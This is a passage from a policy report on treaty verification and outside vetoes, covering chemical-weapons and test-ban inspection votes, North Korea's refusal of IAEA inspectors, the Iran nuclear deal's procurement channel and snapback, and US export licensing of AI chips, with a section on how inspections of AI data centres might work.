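*Article IX* of the convention, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the Council 12 hours after receiving an inspection request to stop the inspection. The Council can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, and only if three quarters of all its members vote against the inspection. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes.

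The state that requests an inspection and the state to be inspected may not vote on whether to block it. If neither sits on the Council, the inspection goes ahead as long as 11 members do not vote against it. If both do, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead as long as nine of them do not vote against it.

Abstentions therefore help the accuser. If 30 members vote to stop the inspection and the rest abstain, the inspection goes ahead even though nobody voted for it. If the Council does nothing before the deadline, that counts as tacit approval.

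Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs votes in favour from at least 30 of the council's 51 members within 96 hours, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If 29 members vote for an inspection and 22 abstain, it does not go ahead. The accusing and accused states may join the debate but not vote. If both were on the council, 20 of the other 49 members could block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining.

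The table assumes that neither country in the dispute has a seat on the council.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop | 30 to approve |
| Deadline | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Fewest members who can prevent an inspection | 31, by voting against | 22, by not voting in favour |
| Fewest members who can secure one | 11, by not voting against | 30, by voting in favour |

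The test-ban rule came out of a long argument that FAS's *Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty's verification rules, calls "red-light, green-light". Some governments wanted inspections to go ahead unless the council stopped them. Others wanted each inspection to need the council's approval, some by a two-thirds majority, which would have been 34 votes. They agreed that an inspection would need 30 votes in favor.

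A test-ban inspection could last up to 130 days, while a challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more. This difference may help explain why governments wanted more control over test-ban inspections. But that control also means that an accused country with 21 friends on the test-ban council could avoid an inspection without any of them having to vote against it.

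A test-ban inspection is harder to stop once it has begun. The inspectors report within 25 days and may then continue unless 26 members, a majority of the whole council, vote within 72 hours to end the inspection. Drilling for radioactive samples and extending the inspection beyond the first 60 days each need 26 votes in favour. Dividing the veto this way is useful because the council can approve a first look without also approving the most intrusive steps.

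### From request to report

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the timetable when a government wants inspectors to visit an undeclared chemical plant in another country. The requesting government names the accused country, the point of entry, the type of site and the suspected breach, and provides the information behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel. The OPCW's Director-General must pass the request to the accused country at least 12 hours before the team arrives.

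The inspection team includes no nationals of the accusing or host country. The accuser may send an observer if the host agrees, and the final report records any refusal.

Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the plant. If the host does not accept the site boundary that the accuser drew, it can propose another, but the new boundary must contain the whole of the original. The host must bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours later, the host's boundary applies.

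The host must let the inspectors inside the accuser's boundary within 108 hours of their arrival, which is the sum of those two periods. With the 12 hours' notice, it could have five days between learning of the inspection and opening the first door. (The timetable is faster for plants that the host has already declared to the OPCW.)

While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits, check departing vehicles, and sample the air, soil and waste water just outside the boundary. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site. This limit probably matters little at a chemical weapons plant, since the production equipment is too large for a person to carry out and the chemicals tend to leave traces.

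Once inside, the inspectors work under "managed access". The host has to allow "the greatest degree of access" but may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit laboratory analysis to whether certain chemicals are present, and limit access to a sample of buildings that the inspectors pick. If it covers a machine, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the machine has nothing to do with the suspected violation, for example by partly lifting the cover.

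The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its headquarters. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of it. The final report, due within 30 days, covers what the inspectors found and how far the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, in which case the accuser may have to pay some of the costs.

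### Why no state has asked for one

No challenge inspection has ever taken place. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed in July 2025 that no member had requested one since 1997, and no later request has come to light. When France and at least one other member had a concern in March 2026, they used a milder procedure and asked the Council to obtain an explanation, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). A country asked for an explanation has ten days to answer but does not have to let anyone in.

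Challenge inspections may go unused partly because the threat of one deters violations in some countries, and successful deterrence would leave little evidence. But the threat did not deter Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. If governments were willing to use challenge inspections at all, they would surely have used one there.

In April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argued that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. If the three governments had enough information to choose targets, they could also have told inspectors where to look.

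One of those targets, the Barzah research centre near Damascus, suggests why they might not have wanted to. OPCW inspectors had already been there twice under a separate Council decision and had found nothing wrong, though Syria had 38 days' warning of the first visit and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have given Syria much less warning, but it could still have found nothing, and Syria would then have had an official report to cite against its accusers. The accuser also has to share some of its evidence, which may reveal how its spies got it.

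Governments also have easier options than an inspection that a state cannot refuse. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and Britain over the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. A government that invites experts to study a poisoning on its own soil, as Britain did after the Salisbury attack in 2018, does not need to demand an inspection of another country's factory.

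By May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW which airports or other entry points inspectors should use, and 20 had given no usable answer about visas. These gaps could delay an inspection, but they do not explain why nobody has requested one.

The most convincing explanation for why no state has requested a challenge inspection is that a request is a public accusation that may well fail to produce proof. The voting rule is unlikely to be the obstacle, since an accuser needs support from so few Council members. The problem has probably grown, because a first request after almost 30 years will look especially hostile. OPCW (2025) noted that its staff cannot start an investigation themselves, so these inspections cannot become routine unless a government is willing to make the first request.

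### North Korea's refusal

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, can seek a special inspection without waiting for an accusation. Under its standard safeguards agreements, its director general can do so if routine visits and the state's explanations do not give the agency enough information. If the state disagrees, the agency's Board of Governors can tell it to cooperate without delay.

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, not just once as it claimed. American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that could help settle the question. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites.

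North Korea refused, replying that the sites were military. The Board gave it a month to comply, but on 12 March it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA referred the case to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalties. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

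The 1994 Agreed Framework between the two countries froze North Korea's plutonium production. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors, and North Korea could postpone a full accounting of its past activities until much of the reactor project was complete. The deal collapsed before the project reached that point. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA never carried out the special inspection.

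The request was still worth making. It exposed the false declaration and led to talks that froze the known plutonium programme for about eight years. But North Korea refused an inspection it had agreed to accept, and it was then able to sell its cooperation back at a good price. A duty to admit inspectors is only as strong as the penalty for turning them away or leaving the treaty. (Iran has since had its own disputes with the IAEA over access.)

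### The American refusal clause

The 1998 US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the country refuse inspections without leaving the treaty. Under section 307 of the law (available on GovInfo), the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility" in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security.

Section 307 conflicts with the convention, under which each member "shall permit" challenge inspections. A host can use managed access to protect its security, but it must still let the inspectors in. Section 307 lets the president keep them out altogether if he judges that a threat "may" exist. The law is valid inside the United States, but under the law of treaties the United States could not use it to justify a refusal to other members.

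Amy Smithson, an arms control analyst, objected while Congress was still considering the clause. In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she wrote that the clause "directly contradicts" what the United States had agreed to. She pointed out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the convention's inspection rules because those rules already protected their secrets. She also predicted that other countries would copy the exemption and use it to refuse inspections that the United States wanted.

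There have been no requests for challenge inspections, so we can't know whether Smithson was right about them. The clause that lets the American president refuse an inspection may be part of the reason, because an American government that demanded entry to a Russian or Chinese laboratory would have to explain why its own president could refuse the same demand. Smithson's basic worry seems sound, since a country that reserves a right to refuse can hardly complain when others do the same.

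### What an AI inspection would expose

An inspector at an AI data centre could learn a lot without seeing any secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could start counting chips immediately and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would reveal the size and layout of the site, which a government might dislike but could probably accept.

The trouble starts when inspectors want to know what the chips are doing. Three kinds of secret are then at risk:

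- **The model's weights.** Anyone who copies these has most of what the developer spent its money on. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.
- **The code.** It could show a rival how to train a better system with the same chips.
- **Customers' data.** People and companies send AI systems medical details, contracts and unreleased products. Harack and colleagues also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that some treaties may have to cover that work.

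Some managed access measures would also work well in data centres. Inspectors could choose at random which chips or which hours of work to examine, as they choose buildings at a chemical plant. Other measures would defeat the purpose of the inspection, such as logging off the computers. At a chemical plant this protects the company's files and barely hinders inspectors, but in a data centre they need to check the computers themselves.

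A more promising model is the rule that laboratory tests may check only whether a banned chemical is present. An AI inspector also needs only a narrow answer, such as whether a data centre has carried out a training run above the agreed limit. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator keeps a record of what its chips have done, and a verifier repeats part of that work in a separate data centre that both sides trust not to leak. If the results match, the record of that part is probably accurate, and the verifier need not take away the code or the data.

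Finding such a data centre would be hard, as Scher and Thiergart admit. Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the hardware. One of Harack and colleagues' main schemes for verifying rules on computation includes a similar facility, whose equipment and code both sides have checked.

Inspectors could also check, without access to code, that the cables linking a group of, say, 128 chips to the outside can carry enough data to answer users' questions but far too little for the group to join a large training run. This would suit data centres that only serve customers. A company that trains large models would need faster connections, so inspectors would still have to find out what it was training.

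The chemical weapons timetable would also be far too slow. An operator with five days' warning, or even 12 hours, could stop a forbidden run, send the weights elsewhere over the network and wipe the machines. Checking lorries at the gates would not detect the transfer. AI inspectors would need tamper-resistant records from long before any suspicion arose, so routine monitoring would be much more important than surprise visits.

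Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors with more physical access could often do without technical methods that are not ready yet. Governments would find that access hard to accept, because it also creates more chances to steal model weights. For now, states could plausibly agree to compulsory chip counts. If a treaty also made them open their most advanced training runs to foreign inspectors, the governments with the most to hide would probably insist on a refusal clause like section 307.

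## The Iran nuclear deal: approved imports and the return of sanctions

When North Korea turned inspectors away in 1993, the Security Council imposed no penalty. Two decades later, the governments negotiating with Iran tried to agree in advance on the penalty for violations. In July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal six days later, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

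The deal, an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, gave outsiders three powers over Iran. They could block its imports of nuclear and dual-use goods, vote on how it should settle a dispute over access to a site, and bring back UN sanctions. The powers over imports and sanctions were due to end on 18 October 2025, while the power to vote on access disputes was to last 15 years.

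### Selling Iran a machine tool

Suppose an Italian company wanted to sell a precision machine tool to a car-parts factory in Iran. Because the tool could also make centrifuge parts, it was on an international list of dual-use goods, and Italy could not allow the sale without the Security Council's approval. Like the ceilings on morphine, this rule bound the selling countries, including those that had no part in the deal.

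Italy would have sent the Council a proposal naming the seller, the buyer, and the purpose and place of use, with a certificate from an Iranian authority confirming that use. The Council would have passed it to the deal's Procurement Working Group. Iran and the six other states in the deal each had a vote there, while an EU official coordinated without voting. The next steps come from EEAS's *Annex IV*, a part of the deal that the EU's diplomatic service published:

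1. Each member had 20 working days to approve or reject the sale, and any member could ask for 10 more.
2. If every member approved, or if nobody had objected after 30 working days, the group recommended approval.
3. A single objection blocked that recommendation. Two members could then refer the sale to the Joint Commission, where the same governments sat with the EU, but the commission needed consensus. The objector therefore had to change its mind.
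4. The recommendation went to the Security Council. It took effect unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days.

Silence therefore counted as approval at both stages, whereas American consent rights over nuclear fuel set no deadline for an answer. At the last step, the Council could overturn the group's advice only by a resolution with nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. In theory it could have overruled a German objection but not a French one, because France could veto the resolution.

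The United Nations (2017) put the time from proposal to decision at 46 calendar days, which is shorter than in most of the licensing systems described so far.

After the sale, Italy had to notify the Council within ten days and be able to check where and how the factory used the tool. Iran had to permit these checks, and the Joint Commission could send experts to help. For specifically nuclear goods, Iran had to give the IAEA access to the place of use.

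### Few requests and few refusals

Governments had submitted 18 proposals by July 2017. They had withdrawn three, the Council had approved 12, and three were pending. Some of the sales posed little threat. Two proposals from early 2017 covered goods that would go to Iran temporarily for an exhibition, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*.

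Iran Watch's *Iranian Nuclear Procurement Faces U.S. Maximum Pressure* reports that the total had reached 44 by about mid-2019. Of these, the Council had approved 29 and rejected five, governments had withdrawn nine, and one was under review. The Council had therefore rejected about 11 per cent of the total, not counting withdrawals as rejections.

Governments submitted 13 proposals between December 2017 and June 2018, but only two in the latest six months that Iran Watch covered. By then the United States had left the deal and restored its own sanctions, which Iran Watch thought might deter both companies and their governments. The United States no longer had a vote in the working group, but it could still stop a sale by deterring the seller. The group kept meeting without the United States, but it had nothing to review at its 99th meeting, in spring 2025, according to the UN Security Council's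 *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025).

The channel also depended on sellers using it. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, criticised the lack of a trustworthy way to investigate purchases Iran may have made outside the channel.

### Up to 24 days to open a site

The IAEA could ask to visit places that Iran had not declared. It first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification, a stage with no deadline. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing. Iran and the agency then had 14 days from that request to agree on access or another way to settle the question. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on "the necessary means", and Iran had three more days to carry them out.

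The commission had eight members, including Iran, and could decide with five votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had exactly five, so together they could overrule Iran, Russia and China.

The American withdrawal made it much harder to force Iran to open a site. Seven members remained, but a decision still needed five votes. The Europeans had only four, so they now needed Russia or China as well. Three votes could now block a decision, down from four, and Iran, Russia and China together had three.

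Even with five votes, the commission could only "advise" Iran on the means of resolving an access dispute, and those means did not have to include entry. But the deal also provided that Iran "would implement" them, so ignoring the advice would breach the deal. The penalty for refusing was the return of UN sanctions. If the complaint took the full 35 days allowed for settling disputes and the Council then took its 30 days, sanctions would return 89 days after the agency first requested access.

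Iran had 24 days to prepare, much longer than the host of a challenge inspection. Whether that was too long depends on what it might have been hiding. Enriched uranium leaves traces that are hard to remove, so inspectors might still find something by then. But the deal also banned computer simulations of nuclear explosions, and Iran could have deleted those within hours.

No vote under this rule is publicly known. A UN official told the Council in summer 2026 that Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and that the IAEA has since been unable to make the extra visits the protocol allows, according to the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Non-proliferation*.

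### A vote on keeping sanctions lifted

Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can normally veto new sanctions. Under that rule, Russia or China could have blocked the return of sanctions if Iran had cheated after the Council lifted them. Western governments would have been reluctant to give up sanctions they might never be able to restore.

The drafters solved this by requiring a vote to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than a vote to restore them. A state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council then had 30 days to hold that vote. If nobody proposed a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the Council did not adopt it, six earlier sanctions resolutions automatically came back into force at midnight after the thirtieth day, a process called snapback.

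France, for example, could restore the sanctions by itself, even if the other 14 Security Council members disagreed, by making a complaint and then vetoing the resolution to keep sanctions lifted. Russia could not protect Iran with its veto, because the only resolution it could block was the one that would have kept sanctions lifted. Germany could also make a complaint, but it has no permanent seat, so sanctions would return only if a permanent member vetoed the resolution or too few members voted for it.

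The complainant could also stop the process by telling the Council that Iran had resolved the problem. That gave both sides 30 days to bargain. If sanctions returned, they would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed, as long as those contracts complied with the deal and the resolutions. This was meant to reassure companies thinking of trading with Iran.

Besides restricting trade, the resolutions restored by snapback require Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, as France reminded the Council in 2026. A single government could therefore withdraw permission for work inside Iran that the deal had allowed.

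### The United States leaves and tries to use the trigger

Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. The deal had committed his government not to reimpose them, subject to the dispute process. From July 2019 Iran took a series of steps away from its own commitments. The United Nations (2020) regretted both these steps and the American measures.

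In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, although it had left the deal more than two years earlier. It argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Most other Council members, including Britain and France, replied that it had given up that status. The Council held no vote. The United States maintained that the old sanctions had returned on 20 September, but few governments agreed, and in practice UN sanctions stayed lifted.

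The resolution named the participants but did not specify whether a state that left the deal could still trigger the return of sanctions. An automatic penalty needs a clear rule on who may start it, because one notice can begin the whole process.

### The European trigger of 2025

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. By then Iran had accumulated more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten nuclear devices by France's estimate. On 19 September the Council rejected a draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Britain and France both said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the sanctions returned on 28 September, after the Council failed to agree on an alternative.

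The three governments had tolerated Iran's breaches for years, and they probably triggered snapback when they did because it would have been of little use to them after October. A veto holder is under pressure to use the veto before it expires, even when waiting might produce a better deal.

Russia and China argue that Britain, France and Germany had no right to start the process, so the sanctions never returned and the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025. According to the Iranian news site Tabnak, China's representative also said that the American withdrawal had caused the crisis, and that the three European countries had broken their own commitments and skipped parts of the dispute process.

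The European case looks stronger on the wording, and China's fairness argument is better than its textual one. The resolution requires only a notice from a participant that *believes* there has been significant non-performance. It encourages the parties to use the deal's dispute process first but does not require it. Nor does it bar a participant that has broken its own promises from giving notice. If the snapback was valid, the October expiry did not happen, because the resolution cancels it when the old sanctions return.

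### Sanctions without a working committee

Since then, the Council has had two incompatible interpretations of the law. The Secretary-General still reports on resolution 2231, and Iran still objects. In a letter of 2 December 2026, Iran's envoy wrote that the Secretary-General had no mandate to report on it, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

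At the summer meeting Russia challenged the Council's right to discuss the subject. It lost by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions, and could not veto the decision because it was procedural. Russia and China had more success in the dispute over the Council's committees. By August the dispute had left the committees without agreed leaders for eight months, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*. They include the committee that is supposed to oversee the Iran sanctions.

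In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). Eight days later Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the panel of experts that investigates breaches of the sanctions. The vote was again 11 to 2 with two abstentions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*), but this time the two votes against were enough to block the draft.

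The drafters protected the return of sanctions from a veto, but not their monitoring. The panel's mandate ran for limited periods, and each extension needed an ordinary resolution. The list of resolutions that snapback restores also omits the June 2015 resolution that last renewed the panel. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports that the United States now plans its own panel outside the Council and will invite other countries to join, although the US ambassador did not explain how it would work.

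### Did the reversed default make enforcement credible?

The reversed voting rule worked as its drafters intended in September 2025. Russia and China opposed the return of sanctions but could not veto it. Under the usual rule, the Europeans would have had no realistic chance of restoring the sanctions.

It is much less clear that snapback influenced Iran. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, while snapback was still available. American sanctions had already taken away much of what Iran stood to lose, which must have weakened the threat. Snapback could also only restore all six resolutions at once, and Iran had warned in 2015 that it would respond by dropping its commitments. This helps explain why the Europeans waited six years to use it.

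The sanctions also did not restore oversight or bring inspectors back. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and by June the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge across all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities. The sanctions cannot be blamed for the loss caused by the bombing.

The objection that snapback left Iran unprotected is serious. When the United States broke the deal, Iran could complain to the Joint Commission and ask an advisory board for a non-binding opinion. If that failed, the deal allowed Iran to notify the Security Council or stop meeting its own commitments. Notifying the Council would have been absurd, because it would have led to a vote on whether to keep sanctions on Iran lifted, which could have ended with Iran punished for an American breach.

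Iran's only practical remedy left was to stop performing its own commitments. The deal expressly allowed a complaining party to do so "in whole or in part", but the resolution made no exception for a state that stopped because another party had stopped first. Using the remedy therefore gave the Europeans grounds for snapback.

Iran did have some protection in 2020, when the other Security Council members refused to let the United States, which had left the deal, use the deal's trigger for restoring UN sanctions. Their refusal kept those sanctions away for another five years. But this protection depended on the members' political judgement and did not stop American sanctions, which were already hurting Iran's trade.

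A fairer design would have penalized an American breach just as automatically, for example by releasing money to Iran from a fund held by a neutral country. The United States might well have refused such a clause. The clause would also have required someone to decide who broke the deal first, which could have brought back the delays that snapback was meant to avoid. Still, reversing the default against Iran alone made the deal easier to enforce but probably gave Iran less reason to keep it.

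Iran now wants more of its benefits in advance. In November 2026 its foreign ministry denied reports of a plan to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent. Iran would not discuss its nuclear programme until the conflict had ended and the United States had lifted its naval blockade, among other conditions, according to *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), a report by Russia's state news agency Sputnik. The war is the most obvious reason for these demands, but Iran would have reason to make them anyway because it lost its sanctions relief in 2018.

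## United States licences for AI chips abroad

Many countries that buy advanced AI chips need approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. This requirement can apply even to chips that have never been in the United States. Most of these countries never agreed to it, whereas Iran agreed to let outsiders approve some of its imports in return for sanctions relief.

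### How American law reaches a foreign chip

Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. The United States claims authority over a sale of these chips from Taiwan to Malaysia through its foreign direct product rules. Broadly, these rules cover a foreign-made item if it was made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory that depends on American equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) contains a version for advanced computing chips. Nearly all advanced chip factories use some American tools, so very few of these chips fall outside the rules.

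American licences act as an outside veto because they also cover re-exports and transfers within a country. A data centre in Abu Dhabi, for example, may need permission from the US government to sell its old chips to another company in the same city.

The controls started with China in October 2022. A year later BIS extended the chip licence requirement to 43 countries to stop China from buying through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over more goods made outside the United States and added controls on chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

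### Caps for most of the world

Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He also said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

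The Biden administration responded in its last days with the diffusion rule, published on 13 January 2025. The rule gave 18 close partners almost unrestricted access to chips, and gave none to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country had a national cap on computing power. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among these middle-tier countries. A company there could avoid the cap by getting certified by the US government, and could then import more than six times its country's basic allowance. The rule also put the weights of some of the most advanced AI models under export control, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

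Like the ceilings on morphine, the chip caps limited buyers by restricting what sellers could supply, but a country could not raise its cap just by submitting a new estimate. The United States alone set the caps. It supplied the chips, and its own companies also wanted them.

The caps were never tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It left the older licence requirements in place. It also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A country that bought Chinese chips to avoid the American veto could therefore still face American export restrictions.

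### Deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Trump visited the Gulf that same week and replaced the general formula with individual deals. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips a year (Chavez, 2025, *U.S. AI Statecraft*). A fifth would go to G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. Nvidia also announced a first delivery of 18,000 chips to HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

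Chavez compared four Gulf projects as they stood in October 2025 and found that they gave the United States very different degrees of control.

| Project | Who runs the computing | Security arrangement made public |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | Microsoft, inside G42's data centres | Binding agreement between the companies, plus US export licences |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI, Oracle and other US firms (expected), on a G42 site | A US–UAE framework with details unsettled |
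| Amazon and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Amazon runs the cloud | Ordinary US export controls |
| Nvidia and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN | Ordinary US export controls |

The second column probably matters more than the third. If Microsoft runs the machines, the US government can order an American company to stop serving a customer. If HUMAIN runs them, the government's main threat is to withhold the next shipment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 top Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions.

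### From chip order to running data centre

An Emirati company that wants to put 20,000 Blackwell chips in a new data centre outside Abu Dhabi may need a US licence, depending on who will receive and use them. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a July rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, waives the licence if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list includes the UAE's government agencies (but not its state-owned companies), eight American technology companies with their subsidiaries, and two Emirati companies, G42 and its affiliate Core42.

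If the company is not on the list, its supplier has to apply for a licence. The company can also ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. A missed deadline does not count as approval under the rule, so the company would presumably stay off the list until it got an answer. BIS judges each request by American "national security and foreign policy interests", so the company has little to support its case beyond its record of compliance.

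A licence would come with conditions. Chavez expected those for the Gulf to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require logs that auditors can check, and give the United States inspection rights. The best-documented example of such conditions is the agreement Microsoft made with G42 when it invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. G42 has to check who its customers are and exclude Chinese ones. Microsoft has considered a "vault within a vault" that would isolate the chips and model weights, physically and in software, from the rest of the building. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and a breach can lead to financial penalties and arbitration in London. The agreement seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs, not G42's other projects.

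The Commerce Department approved the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal as security consultant for a supercomputer with American chips at KAUST, a Saudi research university. The firm's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) argues that such consultants should become a standard part of large chip exports. The paper discloses the firm's commercial interest, and also that its team helped to design G42's security system while at another firm. It reports that KAUST met its licence conditions on schedule and still has the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East. This is evidence that strict conditions can be practical, but the paper concedes that the KAUST and G42 projects both had backing from heads of state and individually negotiated licences, which an ordinary company would not have.

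Even once the data centre is running, the Emirati company cannot choose its customers freely. G42, the UAE's national champion, and Core42 will also lose their places on the approved list on 6 April 2027 unless they have become "U.S. companies" by then or successfully apply to Washington to stay on.

### Permission for chips already installed

On 19 November 2026 BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule and replaced it with a control aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 does roughly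 10^15 FLOP a second in typical training work, so 750 could do at most about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days, far less than the largest training runs use.

The control can also apply long after the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre in Brazil bought its chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs American authorisation. BIS adds linked sites together, so splitting the work between them does not avoid this requirement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a data centre's non-Chinese customer if that customer is training models for a Chinese company. If the data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use.

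The owner of a chip may now need US permission before taking a new customer. This is much closer to the US veto over reprocessing spent nuclear fuel than to an ordinary export control.

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. About 40 countries were already covered, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American companies operating in the five new countries are exempt if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS considers these companies less likely to pass chips to China, and it may be right. But a Malaysian cloud provider that has to wait for a licence when Amazon does not will suspect that the controls serve American business, as the Europeans did in CoCom.

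### Imposed and agreed vetoes in one deal

Malaysia did not consent to the American licence requirement. The United States did not need its consent, because American law binds the sellers, and anyone who breaks it risks losing future supplies. The Commerce Department has also said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. An imposed veto is quick to create and easy to widen. The importing state has no exit clause, and its only sure way out is to do without the chips. But it also has no duty to help the veto holder, and nothing in American export law obliges Malaysia to admit an American inspector.

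The Gulf deals add obligations that the importing countries agreed to. The UAE already needed American licences for the chips, regardless of its consent. In negotiations, it agreed to cooperate on its own soil by adopting security rules compatible with American ones and probably by allowing inspections. In return, it got chips and easier access to some military and space equipment. Both governments helped shape the agreement between Microsoft and G42, but only the companies are parties to it.

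The UAE is vulnerable because its benefits are in an American regulation. BIS can amend its approved list without asking the UAE, and the law lets it skip the usual public notice. By contrast, the US nuclear agreements in force with Japan and South Korea bind both sides and run for decades. Based on public information, the UAE would have a strong political complaint if Washington cut off its chip supply, but probably not a legal one.

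### Chips for China and a vote for Congress

The Trump administration relaxed the rules on selling some chips to China while it tightened those on rented chips. In late 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, and that 25 per cent would go to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

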